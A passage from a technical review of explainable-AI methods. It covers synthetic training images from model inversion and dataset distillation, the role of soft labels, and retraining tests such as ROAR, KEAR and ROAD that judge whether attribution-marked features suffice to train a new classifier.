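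A second version, Adaptive DeepInversion, also rewards images on which the student's probabilities differ from the teacher's. It adds a new batch of images after every 50 steps of the student's training. The table shows the students' accuracy, in percent, on real CIFAR-10 test images as each term is added to the objective.

| Images used for training | VGG-11 teaches VGG-11 | VGG-11 teaches ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 teaches ResNet-18 |
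|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised for the class only | 13.55 | 13.45 | 13.61 |
| With DeepDream's penalties | 36.59 | 39.67 | 29.98 |
| With stored statistics | 84.16 | 83.82 | 91.43 |
| With student–teacher disagreement | 90.78 | 90.36 | 93.26 |
| Teacher's own accuracy | 92.34 | 92.34 | 95.42 |

In the first column, the teacher and student have the same architecture, so the teacher's accuracy also shows what that architecture achieves with real data. The best student comes within 1.6 points of the teacher.

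The first row is a strong counterexample to using predictive accuracy as a measure. In the examples that Yin and colleagues show, the teacher correctly classifies the images from every method, including those that look like coloured noise. But students trained on images optimised only for their class do barely better than the 10% expected from guessing.

The jump in the third row comes from a summary of the training data stored in the teacher. A standard VGG-11 has 2,752 convolutional filters, so this summary consists of about 5,500 numbers. They are averaged over all classes, so they don't directly describe individual classes such as cats or planes. They keep the synthetic images close to the teacher's training data, where its outputs are informative. These general statistics may also make an explanation look realistic, so a feature that appears in the picture of a class isn't necessarily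 one that the teacher uses to recognise it.

The images in the fourth row are even less like an ordinary explanation, because they depend on the student's current mistakes. They are tailored to one student and change throughout its training, so nobody could publish them in advance as a description of the teacher.

Yin and colleagues report their students' accuracy but not their fidelity, which is how often a student agrees with the original classifier. Based on the bounds that link the two measures, the best VGG-11 student's fidelity could be anywhere between 83.1% and 98.4%.

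### Extracting a model's view of its data

In *Interpretability of Blackbox ML Models through Dataview Extraction and Shadow Model creation*, Patir, Singhal and colleagues (2020) argue that a model captures only a particular view of its training data. To explain the model, they synthesise data to reconstruct this *data view*, then fit a transparent surrogate to it, mainly a decision tree. Their experiments use tabular data, such as features of mobile phones or customers' purchases.

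The first method needs only the model's output probabilities. It fills in a record at random and queries the model for the probability of the chosen class. If the probability is below 70%, it changes some of the values and queries the model again, changing fewer values after each failure. It starts over when it runs out of values to change. Records that reach the threshold join the synthetic dataset, up to 10,000 per class.

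On the phone data, a decision tree trained on these records has a fidelity of 92.25%, against 84.75% for a tree trained on the original data. On purchase data with 20 features and five classes, the figures are 93.96% and 90.94%. Patir and colleagues conclude that the synthetic data reflect the model better than its own training data do. That may be true, but the phone dataset has only 2,000 records in total, so the tree trained on synthetic data also had far more examples. A fair control would train the other tree on the same number of random records, labelled by the model.

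The random search stops working well as the number of features grows. On a two-class version of the purchase data, fidelity falls from 100% with 10 features to 81.11% with 30 and 52.13% with 75. For comparison, a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. Patir and colleagues' second method, which trains a generator for each class, does better, with a fidelity of 71.59% at 75 features. But it sends gradients through the model, which someone with only black-box access couldn't do.

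The 70% threshold also removes the cases near the boundary between classes, which Patir and colleagues do deliberately to get a simpler tree. A surrogate needs those cases to place its boundary where the model's is, so removing them makes the explanation easier to read but somewhat less faithful to the model.

### Images distilled from the training data

Dataset distillation starts from the real images. One method, back-propagation through time (BPTT), trains a network on the synthetic images, measures its loss on the real ones, and improves the synthetic images by differentiating through the whole training run. This takes a lot of computation, so most methods use a simpler matching objective instead.

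*Gradient matching* compares the weight changes that the real and synthetic images of a class would cause. For each class $c$, it minimises a distance between $\nabla_\theta L(\theta; S_c)$ and $\nabla_\theta L(\theta; D_c)$, where $\theta$ are the network's weights and $S_c$ and $D_c$ are the synthetic and real images of that class.

*Trajectory matching* compares longer stretches of training. It first records how a network's weights develop on the real data. It then starts a second network at one of the recorded states $\theta^*_t$, trains it on the synthetic images for $N$ steps, and compares the result with the state that the first network reached after $M$ steps:

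$$\frac{\|\hat{\theta}_{t+N}-\theta^*_{t+M}\|^2}{\|\theta^*_t-\theta^*_{t+M}\|^2}$$

Suppose a model has two weights, and training on real images moves them from $(0,0)$ to $(3,4)$. If training on the synthetic images moves them to $(3,3)$, the loss is $1/25 = 0.04$. If the weights don't move at all, the loss is 1.

*Distribution matching* compares the average features of real and synthetic images, as GDM does for graphs, but typically uses networks with random weights.

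*Dataset Distillation by Influence Matching* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) targets the final weights instead. It estimates how removing the entire real dataset and adding the synthetic one would each change those weights, then adjusts the synthetic images until the two changes cancel. The table gives the accuracy of a small convolutional network trained on the results. The last column comes from *A Label is Worth a Thousand Images in Dataset Distillation*, so the comparison with full data is approximate.

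| Dataset | 1 image per class | 10 | 50 | Full training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 49.9% | 72.5% | 78.1% | 81.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | | 49.3% | 57.4% | 56.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | | 31.5% | 33.8% | 38.5% |

On CIFAR-10, training on 500 synthetic images works nearly as well as training on 50,000 real ones. On CIFAR-100, training on synthetic images appears to beat training on the full dataset, but this is probably because the training recipes and labels differ. Tan and colleagues start each image with a soft label from the fully trained model, then optimise the label and the image together. In their CIFAR-100 ablation, the full method with learnable labels scores 57.4%, and a version without them scores 55.0%.

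During optimisation, the synthetic images first became more realistic and then noisier, but they kept improving as training material. Someone who wanted images to show to people would have to stop the optimisation early and accept a less useful training set.

*Accelerating Large-Scale Dataset Distillation via Exploration–Exploitation Optimization* (Alahmadi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracies of 12.9%, 50.0% and 58.9% on ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes, using 1, 10 and 50 images per class. The method starts from randomly chosen photographs and concentrates its changes on the regions that the teacher classifies badly. Without these changes, accuracy is still 11.5%, 48.1% and 58.4%. At 50 images per class, the optimisation adds half a percentage point, and nearly all of the accuracy comes from ordinary photographs with the teacher's soft labels.

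### A different architecture

Tan and colleagues also tested their 50 images per class for CIFAR-100 on several other architectures, including AlexNet and ResNet-18. Accuracy ranged from 45.4% to 57.4%, depending on the architecture. This 12-point gap may be partly because some of these networks would also do worse on the full data.

The images generated by Alahmadi and colleagues work better across different networks. With ten images per class, the standard ResNet-18 reaches 50.0% accuracy, ResNet-50 reaches 55.6%, and ShuffleNet-V2, the weakest of the seven networks in their main comparison, reaches 45.4%. With images from EDC, the method they build on, ShuffleNet-V2 reaches only 29.8%. It isn't surprising that most networks can learn from their images, since these remain close to real photographs.

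Trajectory matching has a more basic problem with larger networks. In *Rethinking Dataset Distillation*, Dey, Sahdev and colleagues (2026) calculated its loss for many small training sets. With ResNet-18 on TinyImageNet, the loss was always about 0.999, although the sets trained networks of very different accuracy. A set that left the network's weights unchanged would score about the same. For this network, the loss therefore gives almost no indication of which images are better.

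### What distilled images contain

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *What is Dataset Distillation Learning?*, examined sets of 100 distilled CIFAR-10 images, ten per class, made with four methods: BPTT, gradient matching, trajectory matching and distribution matching. They asked whether a network trained on such a set resembles one trained on a small amount of real data or one trained briefly on the full real dataset.

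To answer this, they compared networks of similar accuracy. From 520 networks trained on random subsets of the real data, they selected the 20 to 30 whose accuracy was within one point of the distilled network's. They also trained networks on all the data, stopping each one when it reached the same accuracy, after 35 to 130 steps. For all four methods, the distilled network agreed with the early-stopped networks on noticeably more test images than with the subset-trained networks. Accuracy can't explain this difference, because it was nearly the same for all the networks.

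Yang and colleagues also ran the reverse test, training a network on real photographs and then testing it on the distilled images. By step 150, it classified all the images from BPTT and trajectory matching correctly, and about 70% to 80% of those from the other two methods. After that, its accuracy kept rising on real test images but not on distilled ones. Measurements of the loss surface support the same conclusion for BPTT and trajectory matching, but were too erratic to interpret for the other two methods.

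Distilled images of this kind therefore mostly contain what a network learns at the start of training. They would be a systematically incomplete explanation of a finished model, because they leave out what it learned later, which may include the finer distinctions between similar classes.

Individual distilled images nevertheless have identifiable meanings. Yang and colleagues measured the influence of a distilled image $x_d$ on a test image $x_t$ by retraining the network without it:

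$$I(x_d, x_t) = L(x_t;\hat{\theta}_{-x_d}) - L(x_t;\hat{\theta})$$

A large positive value means that the network does worse on $x_t$ when $x_d$ is missing. LLaVA, a model that can describe pictures in words, was then used to label the content of the test images. One distilled car image mainly helped the network to recognise yellow cars, and another helped with cars in parking lots. One distilled aeroplane image helped with planes parked on the ground, and another with jets in the sky. These influences were similar when the training was repeated with a different random seed, and fairly similar when the distilled image was combined with 100 real photographs instead of the other 99 distilled images.

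None of this is visible in the distilled images. Yang and colleagues had to retrain the network without an image, and see which real photographs it then classified less well, to learn that the image stands for yellow cars. Those photographs would be a readable explanation, but the surrogate never trained on them.

The images are also fragile as training data. Some of their pixel values lie outside the range that a screen can display, and when Yang and colleagues clipped the BPTT images to that range, the accuracy of the retrained network fell from 58% to 44%. In some cases, adding 2 to 50 real photographs per class to the ten distilled images made the network worse.

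### How much the labels contribute

The original distillation algorithm gave each image a single class as its label. *Soft-Label Dataset Distillation and Text Dataset Distillation* (2019) extended it to optimise the labels too, and most methods that work on ImageNet-1K now use soft labels from a trained teacher. SRe2L stores 300 soft labels per image, one for each of 300 distorted versions. Each label has one number for each of the 1,000 classes, so an image of about 150,000 numbers needs 300,000 numbers for its labels. *Hard Labels In!* (2025) observes that stored labels often take up more memory than the images.

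In *A Label is Worth a Thousand Images in Dataset Distillation*, Qin, Deng and Alvarez-Melis trained a student on random TinyImageNet photographs with a teacher's soft labels. In one condition, they removed every picture of a class but left the probabilities for that class in the labels of the other pictures. The student still recognised the class almost as well as when those pictures were included. In the other condition, they kept the pictures of the class, with their full labels, but set its probability to zero in the labels of all other pictures. With one image per class, the student's accuracy on that class dropped to 0%. The two conditions gave similar results only at about 50 images per class.

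Similarly, a surrogate could learn to recognise zebras from a summary that contains no zebra images, as long as the labels on the horse and tiger images record how zebra-like each one is. A person who looked only at the images, without the labels, would find no information about zebras.

A student needs fewer images when their labels include more of the teacher's class probabilities. Qin and colleagues measured how many random photographs a student needed to match a teacher with 11% accuracy. It needed about 10 per class when the labels included all 200 class probabilities, and about 40 per class when they included only the 32 largest.

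The best labels for a small dataset come from a partly trained teacher. With one image per class, the most useful TinyImageNet teacher had trained for only 11 epochs (passes through the data). Its top prediction for a photograph of a German shepherd was "bison", with a probability of 2%. *Grounding and Enhancing Informativeness and Utility in Dataset Distillation* (2026) likewise finds that labels from the tenth epoch work better than those of a fully trained teacher at one image per class, but worse at 10 or 50. These results are consistent with Yang and colleagues' finding about early training. They also mean that the labels that give the highest accuracy may not come from the model that needs explaining.

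### The same images with hard labels

To test the effect of removing soft labels, Dey and colleagues retrained ResNet-18 on ImageNet-1K under three conditions: a hard label that names only the class, one soft label per image, and a new soft label for every distorted version of the image.

Two of the tested methods are particularly relevant to explanations. SRe2L applies the idea behind DeepInversion to ImageNet-1K. It normally starts from noise and optimises each image for its class while matching the teacher's stored statistics, so its images come from the model alone. RDED cuts up real photographs, keeps the pieces that the teacher classifies most confidently and stitches them together. Its images resemble the prototypes that Herdt and Otero Baguer use as explanations.

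| Images | Per class | Hard label | One soft label | Repeated soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRe2L | 10 | 2.82% | 14.14% | 30.94% |
| Random photographs | 10 | 5.10% | 19.96% | 28.82% |
| RDED | 10 | 14.34% | 19.27% | 32.10% |
| SRe2L | 100 | 14.89% | 37.33% | 61.38% |
| Random photographs | 100 | 40.89% | 55.65% | 62.87% |
| RDED | 100 | 44.36% | 44.91% | 58.61% |

With repeated soft labels, all three look like good summaries of the full dataset. At 100 images per class, they come within about 7 points of the 65.91% that the full dataset gives for the same amount of computation. With hard labels, SRe2L's images are far worse for training than random photographs. A new network can't learn much of what the teacher's weights and stored statistics put into these images without further help from the teacher.

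The pictures still matter because they determine the inputs on which the student is trained to match the teacher's outputs, and some inputs are much more revealing than others. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, the teacher labelled both optimised noise and DeepInversion images, but the noise worked less well. However, *Unifying Dataset Pruning and Distillation for Efficient Large-scale Compression* (2025) reports that a student can learn from purely noisy images by matching soft labels, in line with *DD-Ranking*'s results. The results may differ because Yin and colleagues optimised their noise until the teacher was confident about it, which leaves less information in the label. The 2025 paper also finds that SRe2L does better with both kinds of label when it starts from real photographs.

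RDED's result with hard labels is more encouraging for explanations. Training a network on ten of its composite images per class gives 14.34% accuracy, almost three times the accuracy from ten random photographs per class. The pieces that a model classifies confidently therefore contain information useful for training. But each composite combines pieces of several photographs, so part of the advantage may come from including material from more photographs. With 100 images per class, the advantage narrows to 3.5 percentage points.

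Of the five large-scale methods in this test, only RDED beat random photographs at every size. *Rectified Decoupled Dataset Distillation* is somewhat more favourable, and finds that Minimax Diffusion also beats random photographs with hard labels on most datasets. Dey and colleagues recommend that researchers stop using repeated soft labels to compare distilled datasets, because the differences between the images almost vanish. They add that someone could probably copy a model with a small set of images and many queries.

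On small datasets, synthetic images can hold a lot of information. A CIFAR-10 network trained with hard labels on ten images per class from trajectory matching reaches 65.3% accuracy, while Qin and colleagues got only 46.3% with random photographs, even using soft labels. On TinyImageNet, ten images per class from DATM, a refinement of trajectory matching, give 19.26% with hard labels, compared with 6.88% for random photographs. When Dey and colleagues gave both sets a teacher's soft labels, accuracy rose to 28.43% and 26.07%, so the soft labels closed most of the gap.

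These are the best results for synthetic images used without a teacher's labels, and the information in those images comes from the training data. Trajectory matching imitates how networks learn the true classes, and its loss, like GDM's, doesn't reward preserving a finished model's errors. Images made from a finished model alone fail as training data without that model's labels.

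## Retraining on the parts of inputs that explanations mark

Other retraining tests keep every training example but blank out part of each one. The experimenter uses a feature attribution method to score the features of every input, then replaces either the highest-scored or the lowest-scored features with a neutral value. The experimenter trains a new model on the altered inputs with their original labels and measures its accuracy on test inputs altered in the same way. Researchers developed these tests to compare attribution methods, but the results also give evidence on whether a model can learn from only the parts that an explanation marks.

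### Deleting the highest-scored pixels

The best-known version is *ROAR* ("remove and retrain"), from *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* by Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018). They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food-101 (dishes), then used attribution methods to score the pixels in each image and replaced the top 10% to 90% with the average colour. For every method and share of pixels, they trained five new networks from random starting weights. If a method finds the pixels that matter, the new networks' accuracy should fall sharply.

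Earlier tests ran the original network on the altered images, which takes much less computation than retraining. But a network trained only on intact photographs may fail on speckled ones because they differ from its training images. When Hooker and colleagues deleted 90% of the pixels in ImageNet images at random, the original network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on such images reached 63.53%, so the images still contained most of the information needed to classify them.

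Hooker and colleagues tested three basic methods. *Gradients* score a pixel by how a small change to it would alter the network's output for a class. *Guided backpropagation* does the same but discards negative signals passing back through the network. *Integrated gradients* average the gradients along a path from a black image to the actual image, then multiply by each pixel's difference from black. SmoothGrad averages any of these scores over noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the scores before averaging, which removes their minus signs. As controls, they used a random ranking and a Sobel filter, which finds edges without using the network.

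The table shows the new networks' accuracy, in percent, when only a tenth of the pixels remain. ROAR leaves the lowest-scored tenth.

| Ranking of pixels | ImageNet, lowest tenth left | ImageNet, highest tenth left | Birdsnap, lowest tenth left | Birdsnap, highest tenth left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.53 | 63.60 | 38.12 | 37.24 |
| Sobel filter | 65.94 | 65.79 | 44.33 | 44.81 |
| Gradients | 66.75 | 67.63 | 56.08 | 57.51 |
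| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 | 71.03 | 59.76 | 62.59 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20 | 70.38 | 60.30 | 62.64 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, gradients | 11.09 | 63.25 | 12.40 | 55.32 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, integrated gradients | 29.41 | 67.55 | 14.93 | 55.89 |

Deleting the pixels that the three basic methods rank highest lowers the retrained classifier's accuracy less than deleting pixels at random. Hooker and colleagues conclude that these popular methods are no better than a random guess at finding the informative pixels. Only SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, a similar method that uses the variance of the scores over noisy copies of the input, did far better.

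The results for keeping the highest-scored pixels, reported in the appendix, are nearly the opposite. Integrated gradients beat random pixels by 7 points on ImageNet and 25 on Birdsnap, while SmoothGrad-Squared with gradients is no better than random on ImageNet. Hooker and colleagues considered this version of the test a poor way to distinguish methods because the scores are close together. That criticism is fair for ImageNet, where a random tenth of the pixels already gives 83% of the full accuracy, but much less fair for Birdsnap.

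The strangest result comes from SmoothGrad combined with integrated gradients on Birdsnap. A network trained on only the highest-scored tenth of the pixels reaches 65.36% accuracy, close to the 66.65% for intact images. But a network trained on only the lowest-scored tenth reaches 64.54%, although those pixels should be nearly useless if the scores measured importance.

### Necessary and sufficient features

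Training a new model without the marked features tests whether they are *necessary*, and training one on only those features tests whether they are *sufficient*.

The deletion and keeping tests can disagree in either direction. An input may contain several cues to its class, as the *GNNX-BENCH* results suggested for graphs. If the target model uses only one, a perfect explanation marks that cue. Deleting it doesn't lower the new model's accuracy, because the new model learns another cue, so the explanation fails the deletion test even though it passes the keeping test.

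The opposite happens in the earlier example where the class is the product of two features, if an explanation marks only one of them. Without that feature, any learner can only guess, so the explanation gets the best possible result in a deletion test. But a learner given only the marked feature must also guess, so nobody could rebuild the classifier from this explanation.

Only the keeping test directly addresses whether explanations can replace data, because it trains the new model on the parts of inputs that the explanation marks, while a deletion test trains it on the remaining parts.

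Even so, keeping is an easier test than retraining on a class-level summary. All 1.28 million ImageNet training images still contribute, each with its own explanation. The test images also arrive with the target model's masks already applied, so the new model can't classify a fresh image without the target model's help. (The GDM appendix experiment, which trained surrogates on local explanations of a few graphs per class, comes closer to replacing the data.)

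These tests also measure utility rather than fidelity. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that ROAR evaluates a series of retrained models, so it mainly indicates whether a method finds the key features of the dataset. A method could do that without describing the model it is supposed to explain.

### The sign issue

ROAR assumes that deleting the features a model relies on leaves little information about the class. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) call this assumption unrealistic in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*. A model may ignore informative features, for example because they are redundant with others, and a faithful explanation will then give them low scores. These features are not deleted, and the new model learns from this *residual information*.

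Negative scores make the problem worse. An attribution explains the output for one class, so a feature that is evidence for another class gets a negative score, ranks at the bottom, and is not deleted. In images of that other class, the same feature gets a positive score and is deleted. Cai and colleagues call the resulting distortion the *sign issue*.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 images in ten equal classes, including cats and foxes. A bushy tail appears in 60 cat images and 90 fox images. The class "cat" therefore has a frequency of 0.1, the tail has a frequency of 0.15, and 40% of the tails belong to cats. Because the tail is more typical of foxes, it gets a negative score in cat images and a positive one in fox images. Deletion removes the tails from the fox images, so the 60 images that still have tails all show cats.

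Mutual information measures how much the tail reveals about whether an image shows a cat. Let $H(q) = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$ be the uncertainty, in bits, of a yes-or-no question whose answer is yes with probability $q$. Before anyone looks at the tail, the uncertainty is $H(0.1) \approx 0.469$ bits. Subtracting the average uncertainty that remains once the tail is known gives, before deletion,

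$$0.469 - \left[0.15\,H(0.4) + 0.85\,H\!\left(\tfrac{0.04}{0.85}\right)\right] \approx 0.469 - 0.378 \approx 0.09$$

and after deletion

$$0.469 - \left[0.06\,H(1) + 0.94\,H\!\left(\tfrac{0.04}{0.94}\right)\right] \approx 0.469 - 0.239 = 0.23$$

Deletion has made the tail about two and a half times as informative about cats. A new model trained on these images can classify 60 of the 100 cats using a feature that counted against the cat class in the target model.

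Cai and colleagues prove a general version of this result using an approximation and the assumption that the shared feature is more common than the class, but neither is necessary. If the feature was more common inside the class than outside it, the information always rises, because removing the feature from all images outside the class widens that difference. The calculation assumes that deletion removes the feature from every image outside the class and from none inside it. Real attributions are less precise, but the effect is visible in Cai and colleagues' pictures of MNIST digits, where the negatively scored pixels of a 7 form a 1 and those of a 9 form a 4.

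A feature can even get a negative attribution for a class whose score it raises. Suppose three classes have equal scores without the feature, so each has a probability of 33%. The feature adds 1 to the score for "cat", 2 to the score for "fox" and nothing to the third. The probability of "cat" then falls to $e/(e+e^2+1) \approx 24\%$, so an attribution based on probabilities is negative.

Hooker and colleagues had already partly tested how signs affect the results. They squared the scores of the basic methods without averaging over noisy copies, so that only the size of a score affected the ranking. Every basic method improved, but only to slightly better than random. The effect of signs can therefore explain why these methods did worse than random in ROAR, but not why SmoothGrad-Squared did so much better.

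### Keeping and retraining

Cai and colleagues' main remedy, which they call *KEAR* ("keep and retrain"), is to keep the highest-scored features and retrain on them, as in Hooker and colleagues' appendix. They argue that KEAR looked like a poor test in the original study because Hooker and colleagues compared signed scores with squared ones, which exaggerated the differences between methods in ROAR.

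They ran both tests on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and STL10, a set of larger photographs in ten classes. The target models were 99.04%, 94.43% and 80.91% accurate, respectively. The table gives the new models' accuracy, in percent, with 90% of the features removed.

| Dataset and test | Random | Gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ROAR | 78.62 | 88.93 | 89.30 | 97.02 |
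| MNIST, KEAR | 78.62 | 94.38 | 97.34 | 98.99 |
| CIFAR-10, ROAR | 63.34 | 74.05 | 84.16 | 79.54 |
| CIFAR-10, KEAR | 63.34 | 72.58 | 83.45 | 83.86 |
| STL10, ROAR | 60.19 | 62.16 | 65.85 | 60.66 |
| STL10, KEAR | 60.19 | 60.42 | 62.71 | 71.99 |

With ROAR, no method beats random deletion, as Hooker and colleagues also found. With KEAR, integrated gradients score highest on all three datasets, and on MNIST a tenth of the pixels is enough to match the target model's accuracy. On CIFAR-10, though, their lead over SmoothGrad is 0.41 points, smaller than the variation between runs.

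On STL10, the pixels that SmoothGrad scores lowest train a better model than those it scores highest. Cai and colleagues suggest that this pattern may mean a method has assigned the signs wrongly. With integrated gradients, the highest-scored pixels train the better model on every dataset, but on MNIST the lowest-scored pixels still give 97.02%, so many pixels besides the marked ones are also sufficient there.

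Full retraining takes a lot of computation, so Cai and colleagues also propose variants that need less. *KAFT* ("keep and fine-tune") starts from the target model and trains it further on 20% of the altered images. *KAFT-C* updates only the final classification layer, with 10% of the images and a tenth of the usual training time, which makes it about 100 times faster than KEAR. *|RAFT-C|* also updates only the final layer, but it deletes the features with the largest scores, whatever their sign.

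With KAFT-C on CIFAR-10, the pixels chosen by integrated gradients give 31.57% accuracy, compared with 19.12% for random pixels. A new network trained from scratch on the same choice of pixels reaches 83.86%. Accuracy is much lower with KAFT-C because it measures how well the target model's existing features work on the masked images. This ties the result more closely to the model being explained, but because KAFT-C starts with the target's weights, it cannot test whether someone could train a new model from the explanations.

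In |RAFT-C|, lower accuracy is better. Integrated gradients reduce MNIST accuracy to 11.35%, the score of a model that always answers "1". On CIFAR-10, accuracy with integrated gradients is 19.65%, slightly worse than the 19.12% for random deletion.

### Integrated gradients on a transformer

Cai and colleagues then used ImageNet to test the two variants that update only the final layer. The models were a ResNet-50, which had 76.13% accuracy before removal, and SwinT, an image transformer, which had 81.47%. The table shows the KAFT-C results in percent.

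| Features kept | ResNet-50, half kept | ResNet-50, a tenth kept | SwinT, half kept | SwinT, a tenth kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 38.11 | 12.98 | 45.39 | 8.01 |
| Gradients | 32.43 | 13.06 | 43.26 | 7.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 31.85 | 18.08 | 42.01 | 27.32 |
| Integrated gradients | 50.13 | 24.74 | 52.03 | 9.92 |
| Smoothed integrated gradients | 56.09 | 35.61 | 68.54 | 42.92 |

Integrated gradients work reasonably well on ResNet-50 but hardly at all on SwinT, where using them to select a tenth of the pixels is only 2 points better than selecting a tenth at random. With |RAFT-C| and half the pixels deleted, they do worse than random selection.

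Cai and colleagues offer two possible causes. First, the model's output may barely change along much of the path from the blank image to the real one, so gradients from this flat stretch dominate the average. Second, the effects of different features may cancel. For the function $f(x_1,x_2) = (x_1-x_2)^2$, $x_1 = x_2$ along the straight path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, so both gradients are zero at every step. Integrated gradients therefore give both features a score of zero, although changing either one alone would change the output. Adding noise to the points along the path avoids exact cancellation, which may be why the smoothed version recovers.

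### Validating a test by the ranking it produces

Cai and colleagues judge ROAR and KEAR by whether they rank explanation methods in the order theory predicts. They expect integrated gradients to beat SmoothGrad because integrated gradients compare each feature with an explicit baseline, and they expect SmoothGrad to beat plain gradients because it reduces noise. They treat ROAR's failure to produce this order as a sign of distortion, and KEAR's success as support for the test.

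This reasoning is circular if the test is meant to find out which methods work, because a test chosen for ranking integrated gradients highest can't provide independent evidence that they are good. Cai and colleagues blamed the test when ROAR ranked integrated gradients poorly, but blamed integrated gradients when KAFT-C did the same on SwinT. They may be right both times, but a theoretical expectation that fails on a standard architecture is weak grounds for rejecting a test. The argument about signs is much better evidence against ROAR because it doesn't depend on which method should rank highest.

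The small experiments may also favour integrated gradients for a reason unrelated to the model. Cai and colleagues fill deleted pixels with the baseline value that integrated gradients uses, and the method gives a score of exactly zero to any pixel that already has this value. If the baseline for MNIST is black, the background scores zero and the highest-scored pixels must lie on the digit. Keeping the brightest pixels would give much the same advantage without using the network.

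Random pixels are too weak a control to detect this. In Hooker and colleagues' keeping test on Birdsnap, the Sobel filter beat random pixels by more than 7 points, although it doesn't use the network at all. It would be more convincing to validate the test on models whose decisive features the experimenter has planted and checked. Hooker and colleagues did something similar for ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which were informative. When they removed features in the order of a ranking that put those four last, accuracy after retraining stayed level until the other 12 were gone, as it should.

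### Information in the shape of the mask

A new model can also learn from *where* pixels are missing. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or right of an image. Deleting the object leaves a hole on the same side, so a new model can classify the image perfectly from the hole, and the deletion test rates a correct explanation as useless. A keeping test has the opposite problem, because an explanation that marks only a meaningless patch of background on the correct side would pass.

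Rong and colleagues separate the two kinds of information. If $C$ is the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the altered image, then

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x')$$

The left side is the information available to the new model. On the right, $I(C;x' \mid M)$ is the information about $C$ that the remaining pixel values add once the mask is known, and $I(C;M)$ is the information about $C$ in the mask alone. The last term reduces the mask's contribution to the extent that the altered image hides the mask. If every deleted pixel has the same colour, the new model can infer the mask from the image, so this term is close to zero.

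To measure the leak, they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 masks alone, with no pixel values. With masks from SmoothGrad applied to integrated gradients, accuracy reached almost 80%, compared with 85% for complete images. Much of what a new model appears to learn from the marked pixels may therefore come from their arrangement. This could help explain why models trained on either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked pixels perform well.

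They fix this by filling each deleted pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the mask much harder to see. With a fixed colour, the ranking of eight attribution methods when the highest-scored pixels were deleted first was unrelated to the ranking when the lowest-scored were deleted first, with a correlation of $-0.01$. The new filling raised the correlation to 0.61. SmoothGrad with integrated gradients, which had been the worst of four related methods under one deletion order and the best under the other, was now the best under both.

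The new filling also makes altered images more like those the original network was trained on. Rankings of attribution methods with and without retraining now correlated at 0.84 or 0.94, depending on the order of deletion, so Rong and colleagues dropped the retraining. The resulting method, *ROAD* ("remove and debias"), takes less than 1% of ROAR's computing time. It is a sensible way to compare attribution methods, but it doesn't train a new model, so it can't show whether the marked pixels are enough to train one.

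Cai and colleagues object to such fillings because many attribution methods define a missing feature by a particular baseline value, so a different filling changes what the scores mean. But the fixed filling they use in KEAR can leak information about the class through the mask.

ROAD doesn't remove every effect of the mask's shape either. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that both ROAR and ROAD favour blurry attribution maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found the same effect in a ROAR test on CIFAR-10, where smoothing its own method's maps raised their score to the level of the best competitors. Blurring a finished map adds no information about the model, so a better score after blurring can't mean a better explanation.

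### Masks that encode the label

The leak can be worse when the attribution depends on a chosen class. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) shows that an attribution computed for the true label can keep the features that favour this label and hide those that count against it. The kept part may then predict the label better than the whole input. In the paper's example, a patient's chance of readmission is 55% given the full hospital note. Leaving out "denies" from "denies chest pain" could raise the apparent chance to 80%.

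Most explanations use the predicted class, because the true one is unknown when the model is in use. Jethani and colleagues prove that these explanations can't beat the full input on average, but can make the predicted class look more certain than it is.

In an extreme case, the mask could mark the first pixel whenever the target model predicts class 1, the second pixel whenever it predicts class 2, and so on. *Hide&Seek* (2026) describes an earlier proof that a system trained to select features can learn such a code if there are at least as many features as classes. If the target model is reasonably accurate, a new model trained on these masks would learn to copy all of its predictions. The masks would then pass a keeping test with 100% fidelity, even though the marked pixels explain nothing and only the target model could produce the masks for new images.

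*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) formally defines a selector as having no label leakage if, once the values of the chosen features are known, also knowing that the selector chose them doesn't change the probabilities of the labels. The one-pixel code is far from meeting this definition, because the label can be read from which pixel was chosen, but hardly at all from the pixel's value.

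Jethani and colleagues avoid the problem by training a single evaluation model on randomly masked inputs and using it to judge every explanation. Random masks contain no information about the class, so the model can't learn to predict the class from the mask. But because the model has already learned the task from random parts of the entire dataset, a good score shows that the marked features are informative to that model, not that a new model could learn the task from them.

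### Training on extracted text

In text, one can keep only the marked words and delete the rest without leaving a visible gap. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) does this with a method called FRESH. A language model trained on the task scores the words of each document, using either gradients or its attention weights. FRESH then extracts either the highest-scored words or the highest-scored continuous passage, and a separate classifier is trained and tested only on these extracts.

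The table compares the best FRESH variant for each dataset with a classifier that reads the full text. The scores are F1, which combines precision and recall, averaged over the classes.

| Dataset | Share of text kept | Full text | Best extracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from film reviews (SST) | 20% | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| News topics (AG News) | 20% | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Results of medical trials | 10% | 0.73 | 0.68 |
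| Full film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Questions about a passage (MultiRC) | 20% | 0.68 | 0.67 |

On long film reviews and MultiRC, training on the extracts works almost as well as training on the full text. Performance drops most on SST, whose sentences average only 17 words, so an extract has three or four words.

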